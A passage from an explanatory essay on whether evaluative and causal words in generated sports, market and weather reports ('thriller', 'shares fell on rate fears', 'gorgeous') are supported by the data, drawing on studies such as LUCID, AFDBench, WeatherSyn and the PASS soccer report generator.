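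Langner and Klabunde connect these errors to the bias and to the lack of a consistent scale across reports. A more direct test would keep a player's figures fixed, switch the result of the match, and check whether the adjectives change. Without such a test, the bias is likely but its size is unknown. It is also unclear whether journalists have the same bias, because their reports contained too few adverbs to measure it.

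The study provides limited evidence about embellishment in ordinary reports. Its evaluative prompt required judgement, so the 156 adverbs show how well GPT-4 judged when told to, not how often it would judge unprompted. The neutral reports could have helped to answer that question, but the adverb analysis covers only the evaluative ones.

The comparison with journalists is also uneven because they knew about earlier matches and the scores by quarter, which GPT-4 did not. They often gave the reason for a judgement, such as a player's form over the previous five games, so a phrase of theirs that fails all four thresholds may still have had good support. About a fifth of the figures GPT-4 copied from its input were wrong, so some of its adverbs may describe incorrect numbers.

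The adverb counts also differ within the paper. The journalists have 12 adverbs in the text but 25 in the threshold test. GPT-4 has 156 in the text, 154 in the count of praise and blame, and 131 in the threshold test. An adverb that covers both points and rebounds may count twice in one place and once in another, but the paper does not explain the differences. Because the samples are so small, these differences could noticeably change the journalists' percentages.

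Both models were also several generations old by late 2026. Sundararajan and colleagues used slightly newer Llama and Qwen models in their play-by-play experiment. Their annotators marked opinions with no basis in the log, such as "classic match", "relentless efforts" and "flashes of brilliance". Llama produced 0.31 of these per 100 words and Qwen 0.61, or about 1.3 and 3.1 per summary. The prompt asked for a narrative style but the summaries were supposed to be objective, so the experiment is closer to normal use than one that asks for judgemental language.

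These rates and the threshold results measure different things. Sundararajan and colleagues set no numerical limits, so a word like "relentless" counted as an error however well the team had played. Two annotators agreed on only four of 13 cases in this category, making it the least consistently applied apart from a small group of miscellaneous errors. Recognising an opinion is also a separate task from checking whether it is supported. The instructions in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), for example, tell a model to label "The room is beautiful" as evaluative without any information about the room.

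*GameCommBench* (2026) divides match commentary into description, analysis and background, and scores each differently. It compares the events in the descriptive parts with a list drawn from human commentary and the state of the game. Such a list is enough to confirm that a player made a three-point shot, but confirming that the shot was "brilliant" would also require an expected value to compare it with.

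### "Clutch", "thriller" and "statement win"

Some dramatic words already have an agreed threshold. The NBA defines "clutch" play as the final five minutes of the fourth quarter or overtime when the teams are within five points, according to a Bleacher Report article on the league's 2025-26 award for the best clutch player. Inpredictable's *Heroes, Goats and Garbage Men* (2016) instead uses win probability, a team's estimated chance of winning from its current position, to sort shots into garbage time, normal play, clutch and "double clutch".

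The two definitions may classify a particular shot differently, but a checker can apply either one if the data include the time of each shot. The table for Harbor and Valley has only quarter scores, so it supports the claim that the match was close at the end, but not the claim that any Harbor player delivered in the clutch.

"Thriller" has no agreed threshold. The obvious candidate is a limit on the final margin, but the standard deviation rule sets that limit badly. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, analysed 11,744 NBA games from 2002 to 2010. Winners averaged 102.1 points and losers 91.7, so the mean margin was 10.4. The root-mean-square margin, which gives extra weight to large wins, was 13.15. The standard deviation follows from these two figures:

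√(13.15² − 10.4²) ≈ 8.0

Under the strong threshold, a margin would count as unusually small only if it were below 10.4 − 8.0 = 2.4 points. Harbor's three-point win would not qualify, although most basketball fans would call it close. Margins cannot fall below one point, while a few very large ones raise both the mean and the standard deviation. A fixed limit such as five points would work better.

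But a close final score does not guarantee an exciting game. Denver beat Chicago 98-97 in November 2010 after leading for 2,601 of the 2,880 seconds. The lead changed only four times, counting each return to a tie as a change.

Lead changes could therefore provide a second threshold. In *From streaks to synergies*, Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026) found an average of 6.68 lead changes per game, with a standard deviation of 5.72, in 7,558 NBA games from 2019-20 to 2024-25. The strong threshold, one standard deviation above the mean, would be 12.4, so a game would need at least 13 lead changes to be called a thriller. Denver's win would not qualify. Charlotte's 108-107 win over Detroit in November 2024 would, with 30 lead changes, several of them in the final minute.

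The number of lead changes can also be misleading. Portland's 122-108 win over Minnesota had five, one more than Denver's win, but they all came near the start, and Portland then pulled away. The average also depends on the seasons covered and how a lead change is defined. Clauset and colleagues found 9.37 lead changes per game in the earlier seasons, so a newsroom would have to define the term before setting a limit.

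The time of the last lead change distinguishes these matches better. Clauset and colleagues model the score difference as a random walk, in which chance decides which team each basket favours. For evenly matched teams, their formula gives the following probability that the last lead change falls in the final five minutes of a 48-minute match:

(2/π) × arcsin √(5/48) ≈ 0.21

Suppose a newsroom allowed "thriller" only when the margin was five points or fewer and the last lead change came in the final five minutes. At most about a fifth of such matches would qualify, so readers would still learn something from the word. The rule would exclude some matches that spectators found thrilling, such as one in which a team nearly recovered from 20 points down without drawing level. But people could check whether a report followed the rule, and developers could build it into a system in advance.

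It would also require more data than many systems receive. Valley led Harbor 77-75 after three quarters, so Harbor took the lead for good at some point in the fourth. The quarter scores don't show whether that happened in the first minute or the last.

*TennisExpert* (2026), a project on automated tennis commentary, uses a language model to score commentary out of 100. Up to 20 of those points are for excitement, meaning how well the tone suits the intensity of the rally. This method can handle phrases that nobody listed in advance, but it relies on another model's judgement instead of a published limit.

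"Statement win" is harder to define numerically because it combines several claims. It suggests that the opponent was strong, that the winners did better than expected, and that other teams or the public should now think more highly of them. League records can support the claim about the opponent, and a predicted margin could support the one about expectations. Bozhidarova and colleagues measure an opponent's strength by its win rate and by PageRank, a network measure that gives more credit for beating teams that have beaten strong teams.

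Both measures can overrate a win because they do not account for an injury to the opponent's best player, or for top teams resting players late in the season once their playoff place is secure.

A numerical threshold can also make a label checkable without making it very informative. The former coach Phil Jackson held that a serious championship contender must win 40 games before losing 20. Bozhidarova and colleagues found that four of five recent champions met this condition, but only half of the teams that met it reached the last four. A program that applies Jackson's rule correctly can still use "contender" for many teams that fall well short of the title.

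Calling a result a "statement win" implies that it changed someone's opinion of the winners, which no match statistic records. A journalist could support that implication by quoting a rival coach, but a system that receives only scores has no such evidence.

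## Causal explanations the data do not contain

"Shares fell on rate fears" is a typical sentence in a market report. It is a causal attribution, a statement that one event or factor caused another. A system that receives the day's prices can confirm that shares fell. If it also receives the day's news, it can confirm that a central banker spoke about interest rates, but not that the speech made anyone sell.

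### What "shares fell on rate fears" means

The sentence compares the day with one that never happened. Let *r* be the day's return, meaning the percentage change in price, and *r₀* the return there would have been without the news about rates. The claim is then

r < r₀

Without the news, in other words, shares would have fallen less or even risen. The price series contains *r*, but no record contains *r₀*, so a writer has to estimate *r₀*. The word "fears" also adds a claim about what investors felt.

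A list of same-day news does not establish why share prices moved. Most lists include possible explanations for both a rise and a fall, and they omit what investors already expected. Pearce and Roley, in *Stock Prices and Economic News*, used surveys of market participants to separate the expected part of economic announcements from the surprise. Their results supported the hypothesis that only the surprise moves share prices. A rise in interest rates that everyone expected may therefore have no effect on the day, and a smaller rise than expected could push shares up.

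Consider an invented share index that falls from 5,000 to 4,980 on a Tuesday, a loss of 0.4%. Over the past year its daily returns averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.8%. The day's news includes a central banker's warning that rates may stay high, a retailer's poor results and an oil company's good ones. The fall is half a standard deviation:

(−0.4 − 0) ÷ 0.8 = −0.5

If returns follow a normal distribution, the index falls by at least this much on about 31% of days, or roughly 78 of the 252 trading days in a year. Most of those days will have no speech about interest rates.

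The attribution could still be true. Without the speech, the index might have risen by 0.2%, in which case the speech lowered its return by 0.6 percentage points. But a fall this common gives a writer no reason to think anything unusual caused it.

Timing within the day is better evidence. If the index had already lost 0.4% before the central banker began to speak, the speech is an unlikely cause unless its contents had leaked. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021, revised 2025), a study of newspaper explanations, shows a day when US shares jumped by more than 3% after the US Federal Reserve announced a surprise rate cut. The researchers also measured how concentrated each day's movement was in one short period, by dividing the largest 15-minute move by the sum of all the 15-minute moves. The more concentrated the movement, the more clearly and confidently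 the next day's newspapers explained it.

Comparable assets can also help test an explanation. Fear of higher rates should also raise government bond yields, so if yields did not move on Tuesday, the explanation looks weak. Baker and colleagues applied a similar check to industries. For example, when newspapers blamed a fall on bad news about the Iraq war, shares in defence companies should have held up better than other shares. Across the jumps they could check this way, industry returns fitted the newspapers' explanations.

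A system that receives only closing prices for one index can check the usual size of a move, but not its timing or what happened to other assets.

### How well people explain market moves

Human-written market reports are a natural standard for generated ones, but economists have found that people often struggle to explain price moves too. *What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, working paper 1988, journal article 1989) tried to measure how much of the movement in US share prices identifiable news could explain.

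They began with economic news, which they defined as the difference between actual figures and predictions based on past data. They calculated this difference for seven measures, including dividends, industrial production, inflation and interest rates, for each month from 1926 to 1985. This news explained about a fifth of the variance in monthly returns. A looser method, which also counted economic figures from the following two months, explained between 29% and 39%, although some of that may reflect the effect of share prices on the economy.

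Cutler and colleagues then examined 49 major political, military and policy events between 1941 and 1987. The market moved by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days. They chose only events that were the lead story in the *New York Times* and that its business section reported as affecting investors, so the sample should exaggerate the effect of such news. Even so, many of the moves were small; the index rose by 0.29% on the day the United States invaded Grenada.

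Finally, Cutler and colleagues listed the 50 largest daily market moves since 1946 beside the newspaper's explanations. Some causes were obvious, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, when the market fell by 6.62%. For a fall of 6.73% in September 1946, the newspaper found "no basic reason for the assault on prices". For the crash of 19 October 1987, when the index lost 20.47%, it cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit. Those worries, even if real, hardly explain a fall of that size in one day. The researchers judged that on most of the 50 days the news that the press cited was not particularly important. They concluded that it would be difficult to explain even half of the variance in share prices from public news about companies' underlying value.

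Other economists disagree. *New Evidence for the Present-Value Model of Stock Prices* (Frydman, Goldberg and Mangee, 2015) found that news about fundamental factors largely drives share prices, by changing the market's forecasts of dividends and interest rates.

Baker and colleagues asked whether journalists could identify a trigger at all. More than 45 trained readers classified newspaper articles about 8,049 large daily stock market moves in 19 countries. The US sample covers all 1,179 rises and falls of at least 2.5% between 1900 and 2023. They also looked at some smaller US moves, and the share of articles without an explanation rose sharply as the moves became smaller.

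| Size of the day's move | Articles offering no explanation |
|---|---|
| More than 2.5% (1945–2019) | 9.6% |
| 2.0% to 2.5% (1945–2019) | 17.2% |
| Ordinary days (small random sample) | 43% |

The last row is the most relevant to automated reports, because most trading days are ordinary. A program that names a cause for every daily move gives explanations far more often than financial journalists do. But the figures do not measure how often the journalists were right, and the sample of ordinary days was small.

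Newspapers also disagree about why prices move. On 26 December 2018, US shares rose by about 5%. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that traders were "left scratching their heads". The *New York Times* credited early reports of strong holiday shopping, and the *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations, including a planned visit to China by US officials. A program trained on these articles would learn three different accounts of the same rise.

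There is good evidence that many of the newspapers' explanations are not arbitrary. Moves that journalists attributed to monetary policy happened much more often on or just after Federal Reserve meeting days, and moves they attributed to elections happened more often after elections. Explanations have also become easier to find, as the share of large moves without one fell from about 35% to 10% over 90 years in both the United States and Britain. Baker and colleagues accept that some bias in coverage may remain, and they did not test whether the news justified the size of each move. Their results are compatible with those of Cutler and colleagues, because a journalist can identify what started a fall without knowing why it went so far.

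### Narrative bias

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee et al., 2026) uses the term narrative bias for language models' tendency to produce "coherent causal explanations that are not justified by the available evidence". For example, a model shows this bias if it writes "Shares fell on rate fears" when it had only prices and headlines. The term also covers selective summaries, such as one that presents a company's results as a clean story of growth and omits scattered warning signs.

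Kong and colleagues argue that next-word training rewards fluent text more than an accurate picture of uncertainty, so a model given noisy financial data joins unrelated signals into one story. This explanation is plausible, and systems trained on basketball reports learned to write "persevered" in a similar way. But Kong and colleagues did not test any model's output. They rely on other research, including a study that found models' summaries tend to make neutral or negative text sound more positive.

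To measure how much attention researchers pay to the problem, they reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance, published at major conferences from 2023 to 2025, and counted how many mentioned each of five biases. No bias was mentioned in more than 28% of the papers. Look-ahead bias, which means using information from after the date of a simulated decision, was mentioned in 26.8%. These figures don't measure how often the researchers' systems had the biases.

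Kong and colleagues also surveyed researchers and practitioners. Only 50 of the 112 people who began the survey completed all the required questions. Of those 50, 60% rated narrative bias as very or extremely critical to the reliability of models in financial decisions. These ratings measure how concerned the respondents were about the bias.

One of their proposals would produce the missing evidence by giving a model scrambled or irrelevant inputs and checking whether it still writes a detailed causal story. For a market report, a tester could shuffle the daily prices and keep the same headlines. If the model still wrote that shares fell on rate fears, its explanation would not depend on when the prices moved.

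### The LUCID benchmark

*Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' causal accounts of markets more directly. Its benchmark, LUCID, contains 937 events from *Guardian* news articles published between 2018 and 2025. It pairs each event with the previous 63 trading days of 20 financial indicators, such as share indices, gold, oil, the dollar and government bonds.

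The test has three steps:

1. A model reads the event and the price histories, then draws a causal graph. Arrows run from the event to the indicators it affects directly, and from those to others. Each arrow has a direction, up or down for a direct effect, and a short explanation.
2. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, forecasts the indicators for the next 7 or 15 days, once from the price histories alone and once with the graph added. It does not see the event or the written explanations.
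3. The researchers compare both forecasts with what happened. If the graph captures something useful about how the event affected the market, the second forecast should be better.

They scored the forecasts on the average error for the indicators in the graph and on the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of daily returns across all 20 indicators. The table shows how much each score changed when the forecaster received the graph, so a negative number is an improvement.

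| Model that drew the graphs | Average error | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +3.95% | −2.40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.86% | +6.12% |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.90% | +3.34% |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.32% | +0.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.51% | +3.65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.72% | +6.89% |

No model improved both scores, and most of the graphs made the forecasts worse. To check whether the forecaster could use graphs at all, Zheng and colleagues also gave it graphs they had built with hindsight from the actual price moves, which cut the average error by 13.56%. The Llama 3.3 70B graphs produced a lower average error than shuffled graphs or graphs the same model had drawn for other events, so they did contain some relevant information.

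The written explanations show that a model can generate a cause without regard to the event. Llama 3.1 8B explained a rise in gold with "Investors seek safe-haven assets, increasing gold demand" for 87 different events. One was the market crash of 12 March 2020, when analysts said investors were selling gold to raise cash. Another was Russia's announcement in February 2022 that it was withdrawing some troops from the Ukrainian border, which one analyst said had reduced demand for gold. Lede AI's templates had a similar fault, attributing every shutout to "a suffocating defense."

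Some explanations also contradicted the graph. For a story about possible British sanctions against China, the same model wrote that the dollar would strengthen but marked the effect on the dollar as downward.

Llama 3.1 8B reused identical wording in 58% of its explanations of direct effects, GPT-5 in 12.5% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 0.05%. But varied wording is not evidence of better reasoning, since Gemini's graphs did not improve either score.

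The benchmark measures whether a graph is useful for forecasting, not whether it is correct. Several mechanisms can produce the same price moves, and a correct account of one event may help little if other news dominates the following week. The prompt also told models to draw the effects of an event, so the results can't show how often they would add a cause unprompted in an ordinary report. GPT-5 and Gemini ran at their low reasoning settings, and by late 2026 OpenAI and Google had released stronger models. The results give reason to distrust the explanations of these six models, but newer ones may do better.

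### Causes in generated market reports

In *AI Analyst*, Fons, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) at the bank J.P. Morgan studied complete reports. They gave GPT-4o and four other models a year of daily prices for a share index and asked for an analyst-style summary. Some prompts also included technical indicators, which are statistics calculated from the prices, but none included news.

One generated report described the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from February 2020 to February 2021. It correctly gave the low of 2,237.4 on 23 March, but it also linked the fall to the COVID-19 pandemic and said that fiscal stimulus, monetary policy and optimism had "seemingly" helped the recovery. The price data contain nothing about a pandemic or a stimulus, although many economists would accept this account. The model must have identified the period from its dates and added information about 2020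 from its training data.

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort segments of the reports into three categories: direct references to the data, financial interpretation, and external knowledge such as political or economic events. An expert then checked 787 segments from 52 reports and assigned only 37 of them, or about 5%, to external knowledge. GPT-4o had found 17 of the 37. (The published table swaps the accuracy scores for interpretation and external knowledge, but the counts beside them are clear.)

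The 5% figure probably understates the number of unsupported causes. Fons and colleagues' definition of financial interpretation includes explanations of price fluctuations that do not mention outside events. A sentence attributing a fall to nervous investors could therefore count as interpretation, although a price series contains no data on investors' mood. Fons and colleagues also note that hedged guesses about what caused a trend could fit either category.

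GPT-4o mentioned outside events less often as the price data approached and passed the end of its training data, and its short reports used more hedging words such as "possibly". This suggests it recalled causes from its training data instead of inferring them from prices. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the earlier period included the pandemic, which gave any writer more to mention.

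A model's explanation may be accurate if its training data covered the period well. That data does not include yesterday's trading, so unless the model is given news, it can only omit the cause or supply an unsupported one. Fons and colleagues did not count false causes, and they used models from 2024 or earlier, so their study cannot show how often current systems supply unsupported causes.

### Momentum, turning points and the hot hand

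Sports reports use causal language in a similar way. "Momentum swung to Harbor after half-time" could simply mean that Harbor outscored Valley in the second half, which the quarter scores support. It could also mean that Harbor's early success in that half made further success more likely. "A half-time talk turned the game" is a stronger claim, because it implies that Harbor would have done worse without the talk.

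Harbor lost the first half by ten points and won the second by 13, a swing of 23. Under Clauset and colleagues' random-walk model, a swing like this can happen without any cause at half-time. If the two halves are independent and equally variable, the difference between their margins has the same spread as the final margin, 13.15 points, so Harbor's swing is

23 ÷ 13.15 ≈ 1.75 standard deviations

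A swing at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance in about 8% of matches, or nearly 100 of the 1,230 in an NBA regular season. The true figure is probably a little lower, because 13.15 includes lasting differences in strength between teams, which affect both halves equally. A reporter who looks for a turning point in each of those matches will usually find a talk, a substitution or a timeout near the right moment.

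The best-known claim about momentum is the hot hand, the belief that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Streaks alone are weak evidence for it. A player who makes half their shots and takes 20 in a match has about a 48% chance of making at least four in a row, even if each shot is independent of the last.

In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the belief that players are more likely to make a shot after a hit than after a miss. Philadelphia 76ers players made 51% of their shots after a hit and 54% after a miss. The researchers also found no reliable effect in a controlled shooting experiment with college players, and concluded that people see patterns in random sequences. For decades, researchers treated the hot hand as a standard example of a cognitive illusion.

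In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in the statistics. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times and calculates the share of heads among the tosses that follow a head. There are eight possible sequences, and in two of them no toss follows a head. The shares for the other six are:

| Sequence | Share of heads after a head |
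|---|---|
| HHH | 1 |
| HHT | ½ |
| HTH | 0 |
| HTT | 0 |
| THH | 1 |
| THT | 0 |

The average is 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. In short sequences, a player with no hot hand will therefore appear, on average, to shoot worse after hits than after misses, and a player who shoots equally well after both may have a hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias in the 1985 controlled experiment, they found substantial evidence of streak shooting.

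Games are harder to analyse than experiments, because defenders respond to a player who is scoring and the player may attempt harder shots. In *The Hot Hand* (2014), Andrew Bocskocsky, John Ezekowitz and Carolyn Stein used NBA data on player positions to adjust for the difficulty of each shot. They estimated that recent success raised a player's chance of making the next shot by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

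The hot hand is therefore probably real, but in matches it appears to be much smaller than sports reports suggest. A box score doesn't record the order of a player's shots, so it can't show that someone made five in a row. A play-by-play log can show that, but one match contains far too few shots to detect an effect of two percentage points. Neither record can therefore show that the first four baskets helped produce the fifth.

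## Emotional tone in weather reports and partisan match reports

A weather forecast leaves less room for emotional language than a match report because many of its words have agreed numerical meanings. On the Beaufort scale, for example, a gale is a wind of 34 to 40 knots. If the predicted wind speed is 36 knots, a program can write "gale" and a checker can confirm the word against that number. The word may alarm a sailor, but the data support it. Match reports for one club's supporters, by contrast, are meant to be emotional, and reports for opposing supporters can describe the same goal as deserved or lucky.

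### Forecast words with fixed meanings

When each word in a vocabulary stands for a fixed range of values, a writer can choose the word from the number alone. Many everyday forecast words have no such range. In *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, Reiter and Sripada (2002) studied 1,099 forecasts for offshore oil rigs, written by five forecasters. They also had the computer predictions that the forecasters used. The study was part of SumTime, a University of Aberdeen project on summarising data recorded over time.

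One forecast for 4 October 2000 said that the wind would become south-southwesterly at 10–14 knots "by midday" and southwesterly at 24–28 knots "by evening". The data first match these descriptions at 12:00 and midnight, so the forecaster apparently used "by evening" to mean midnight.

In *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases from a Parallel Text-Data Corpus*, Reiter and Sripada repeated the analysis with a better method of matching phrases to data. The same forecaster meant midnight in 80 of 91 uses of "by evening", while another meant 18:00 in 27 of 34. The forecasters agreed much more on "by midday", which meant 12:00 in 191 of 239 cases. The matching was imperfect, but it gave the expected time in 86% of cases for phrases with an obvious meaning. Reiter and Sripada knew of standard terms for cloud cover and precipitation, but none for time phrases.

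Forecasters also differed in how they used words with different connotations. "Easing" sounds gentler than "decreasing", and two of the forecasters tended to keep "decreasing" for drops in wind speed of roughly 10 knots or more. For two others, the best rule the researchers could find never produced "decreasing". Neighbouring words also affected the choice. Before "variable", one forecaster wrote "easing" all 19 times, and another wrote "falling" 61 times out of 64. A reader who finds "easing" reassuring may be responding to one forecaster's habit rather than to the weather.

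The public is no more consistent. When researchers for a dictionary of American regional English asked people to complete the sentence "When the wind begins to increase, you say it's...", they received 228 different answers.

A program can at least choose words consistently. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) describes SumTime-Mousam, a forecast generator with fixed rules for turning data into words. Its vocabulary leaves out words that only a few forecasters used or that different people understood differently. In an evaluation, forecast users preferred its texts to those of human forecasters, partly because of the word choice. This suggests that readers don't necessarily find a restricted vocabulary dull, although people who plan work on an oil rig may value precision more than the general public does.

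### "A gorgeous February day"

In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write like professional forecasters by rewarding it for using their vocabulary. They collected 7,732 Area Forecast Discussions, in which US National Weather Service meteorologists explain the reasoning behind their forecasts. The discussions came from 13 offices and dated from January to April 2026. They paired each discussion with a prediction for a single place and time from WeatherNext 2, Google's AI weather model.

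They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024. For each input, it wrote four discussions, and the training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Three rewards determined the score:

| Reward | How a discussion earned it |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 point if any temperature in the text was within 3°F of the input, 0.5 if within 10°F, otherwise 0.1 |
| Weather pattern | 0.4 for the wind direction, 0.3 for high or low pressure, 0.3 for warm or cold air |
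| Format | Up to 0.3 for professional vocabulary, and the rest for standard headings and section markers |

Singh and colleagues tested the model on 1,033 discussions from two offices left out of training. Its style score rose from 0.318 to 0.619, a gain they attribute mainly to the format reward. The score uses a list of 11 technical words, such as "trough" and "advection", and measures how many of those in the human discussion also appear in the generated one, so it reflects professional vocabulary rather than emotional tone.

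The grounding score, which measures whether the text uses its input correctly, rose from 0.881 to 0.940. It is the average of three checks:

G = (T + W + P) ÷ 3

*T* is 1 if any number in the text is within 3°F of the input temperature and 0.5 if the closest number is within 10°F. *W* depends on whether the correct wind direction appears, and *P* depends on whether the text correctly identifies high or low pressure.

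The paper prints one example of the trained model's output, for Louisville, Kentucky. It begins "It is a gorgeous February day, with mostly clear skycover" and gives temperatures in the mid to upper 60s. The printed input lists a temperature of 68.2°F, a southwesterly wind and a pressure of 1014.5 hPa, then ends in an ellipsis, so the model received more data than the example shows.

None of the three checks can detect "gorgeous". If the model had written "a miserable February day" instead, *T*, *W*, *P* and the grounding score would be the same. The style score would not change either, because neither adjective is on the list of 11 words. The temperature check also handles ordinary forecast language poorly. If it reads "upper 60s" as the number 60, the phrase is 8.2 degrees off and earns only half a point, although it describes 68.2°F correctly.

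"Gorgeous" is a plausible description, since the upper 60s are unusually warm for Louisville in February. A forecast office could define a gorgeous day by its temperature, cloud, rain and wind, but the paper gives no such definition. Its list of input fields also doesn't include cloud cover. Unless the full input had a field missing from that list, "mostly clear" is unsupported, as is any judgement that depends on a clear sky.

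In the same example, the generated text and the human discussion both mention a "moisture-starved boundary", a weather front with little moisture. It is hard to see how a model could detect a front across the region from values for one place and time, though Singh and colleagues present the match as a success. The model may have learned the phrase from this discussion or a similar one, since Louisville was not one of the two offices left out of the training.

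When Yu and colleagues trained a model only to write better, its summaries became less faithful. AFDBench's grounding score checks only temperature, wind and pressure, so a model can add unsupported claims without lowering its score if those values are correct. This weakens the benchmark's apparent evidence that style and faithfulness can improve together. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that the model might pass the temperature check by mentioning many temperatures, and that no forecaster evaluated its output.

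### Misleading emphasis

In *WeatherSyn*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a criterion that could cover such additions. They trained another small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write four-day forecasts for 31 US cities from maps of current conditions. Four larger language models ranked its forecasts against those of other systems, and three experts corrected the rankings. One ranking was based on how well each forecast summarised the main weather signals without "misleading emphasis" or irrelevant detail.

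The WeatherSyn criterion applies to a whole report, whereas AFDBench's checks apply to single values. Under the WeatherSyn criterion, it is a fault for a forecast to give the correct temperature and wind but spend most of its length on a small chance of showers, which may lead readers to expect a wet day.

The rankings do not show how often it happened, though, because they also covered clarity and brevity. After the experts' corrections, the best version of WeatherSyn came first for 30% of the 144 forecasts and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for 31%. The judges also compared each forecast with a human forecaster's report rather than with the weather data, so a model could have called the day gorgeous without penalty if the forecaster had done so.

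The main tests also removed much of the opportunity for misleading emphasis. Every system's prompt listed the topics to discuss on each day, such as wind or humidity, and the researchers took those topics from the human report. When they trained and tested WeatherSyn without this list, its topics matched the human report's only 16% of the time, compared with 94% with the list. Without the list, it matched most often on fronts and pressure systems, and hardly ever on wind or temperature. Zheng and colleagues attribute this difference between topics to how often each appeared in the training reports, but that can't be the whole explanation, because temperature appeared almost as often as pressure systems.

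Their automatic accuracy measure is even less sensitive to tone. It sorts statements into 18 categories, grouping "dangerous wind" with "strong winds" and "cool" with "frigid", and even puts "windy" under light wind. A model could therefore replace "strong" with "dangerous" in every forecast without lowering its score.

Some of the tone in the published examples is strange. For San Diego, GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted "a respectful marine layer" (a marine layer is cool, damp air from the sea). The forecaster had predicted dry, slightly warmer weather with gusty winds in the mountains.

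Developers can also remove such language from the training texts. *SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026), a collection of 1.37 million forecast discussions paired with weather maps, includes only sentences with keywords such as "trough", "ridge" and "cold front". The sentence about the gorgeous February day contains none of the six keywords listed in the paper's main text. But this kind of filter selects sentences by topic rather than tone, so one containing "a nasty cold front" would pass.

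### Two reports of one match

Some developers want their reports to be emotional. Van der Lee, Krahmer and Wubben (2017) describe PASS, a program that writes two Dutch reports of each soccer match, one for each club's supporters. They took its templates from match reports on clubs' own websites and kept separate sets for wins, draws and defeats.

To describe a goal, PASS works through these steps:

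1. It finds the types of template that could describe the goal, such as "equaliser" or "early goal".
2. It checks which of them fit the match data.
3. It picks a template at random, favouring those with more conditions because they are more specific.
4. It fills in the names, times and scores.

The paper prints both reports of Achilles '29's 2-1 win over Dordrecht. Janga scored for Dordrecht after 10 minutes, Van Steen equalised in the 48th minute and Thoone scored the winner in the 88th. The wording below is the paper's English translation.

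| Event | Report for Achilles '29 fans | Report for Dordrecht fans |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "Thoone slays Dordrecht" | "a sour defeat" after "a promising start" |
| Janga's goal | "a beautiful goal" that came "out of nowhere" | No evaluation |
| Van Steen's equaliser | "well deserved" | One of "two lucky goals" |
| Thoone's winner | "the winning goal" | The other of the "two lucky goals" |

Both reports use the same record of the match, so the difference between "well deserved" and "lucky" comes from the choice of audience and from what club writers wrote about other matches. The bias is not entirely consistent, since PASS called only one goal beautiful, and it did so in the report for Achilles fans, about a goal their opponents scored.

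In the first evaluation, 20 students read both reports of ten matches and identified the intended supporters in 91% of cases. They rated the texts 5.64 out of 7 for clarity and 5.36 for fluency.

Van der Lee, Verduijn and colleagues (2018) compared PASS with human writers in *Evaluating the text quality, human likeness and tailoring component of PASS*. They gave journalism and communication students the same match statistics and asked them to write for one club's website. This is a fairer comparison than one with journalists' match reports. Sixty other students then read both kinds of text alongside the statistics and identified the club each text was written for in almost 79% of cases, with no significant difference between PASS and the human writers.

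Readers rated PASS's reports about 0.3 points lower than the human-written ones for clarity and fluency, but about 0.3 points higher for correctness. The correctness score combined a question about extra or wrong information with one about omissions, so it does not show whether readers accepted words like "lucky". Readers also mistook PASS's reports for human writing 60% of the time, and some gave the emotion or enthusiasm in a report as their reason.

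It is less clear whether supporters enjoy the bias. In a second experiment, 171 fans of Ajax, Feyenoord or PSV each read four reports of their club's matches, written for supporters of either their club or the opponent. The intended audience made no significant difference to how appealing or clear they found the reports. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest that the fans may have expected computer-generated text to be dull. The matches were also old, so the fans were unlikely to remember them, which may have weakened any reaction.

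### Whether taking sides changes what the data support

Van der Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data support phrases such as "lucky goals", but say readers can take them as one side's subjective view. Supporters' opinions are a normal part of sport, and few people would expect a club's website to be neutral.

This defence works for some of the phrases. The result is enough to justify "a sour defeat", since supporters normally dislike losing. "A promising start" is reasonable because Dordrecht scored after ten minutes and led until after half-time.

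"Lucky" is different because it implies something about how the goals happened, such as a deflection or a goalkeeping mistake. A biased Dordrecht fan who saw the goals would have some basis for the word, but PASS had only details such as the scorer, the time and any assist. Its developers could write a rule that calls the opponents' goals lucky whenever the reader's club loses, but the word would still be unsupported because the rule would depend on who is reading and not on the goals.

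"Well deserved" would be easier to support, because the researchers collected statistics on shots, possession and passing that PASS did not use. They propose connecting evaluative remarks with match statistics in future work. For example, if a program also had the time of each shot, it could follow a rule that an equaliser is called deserved only when the scoring team has had more shots on target than its opponent up to that point. This rule would sometimes require the program to praise the other club, making the report less partisan but easier to defend.

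Declaring a side affects whether a phrase misleads, which is the test in Reiter's 2025 definition of hallucination. A reader who knows that a report is for Dordrecht fans may not believe that the goals were lucky. But tone alone is an unreliable way to declare a side. In the 2018 study, readers who were asked to look for the intended audience still chose the wrong club about one time in five. A label above the report would be clearer. Neither evaluation tested whether readers who recognise the bias also discount what the report says.

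### Tone in rewritten and summarised news

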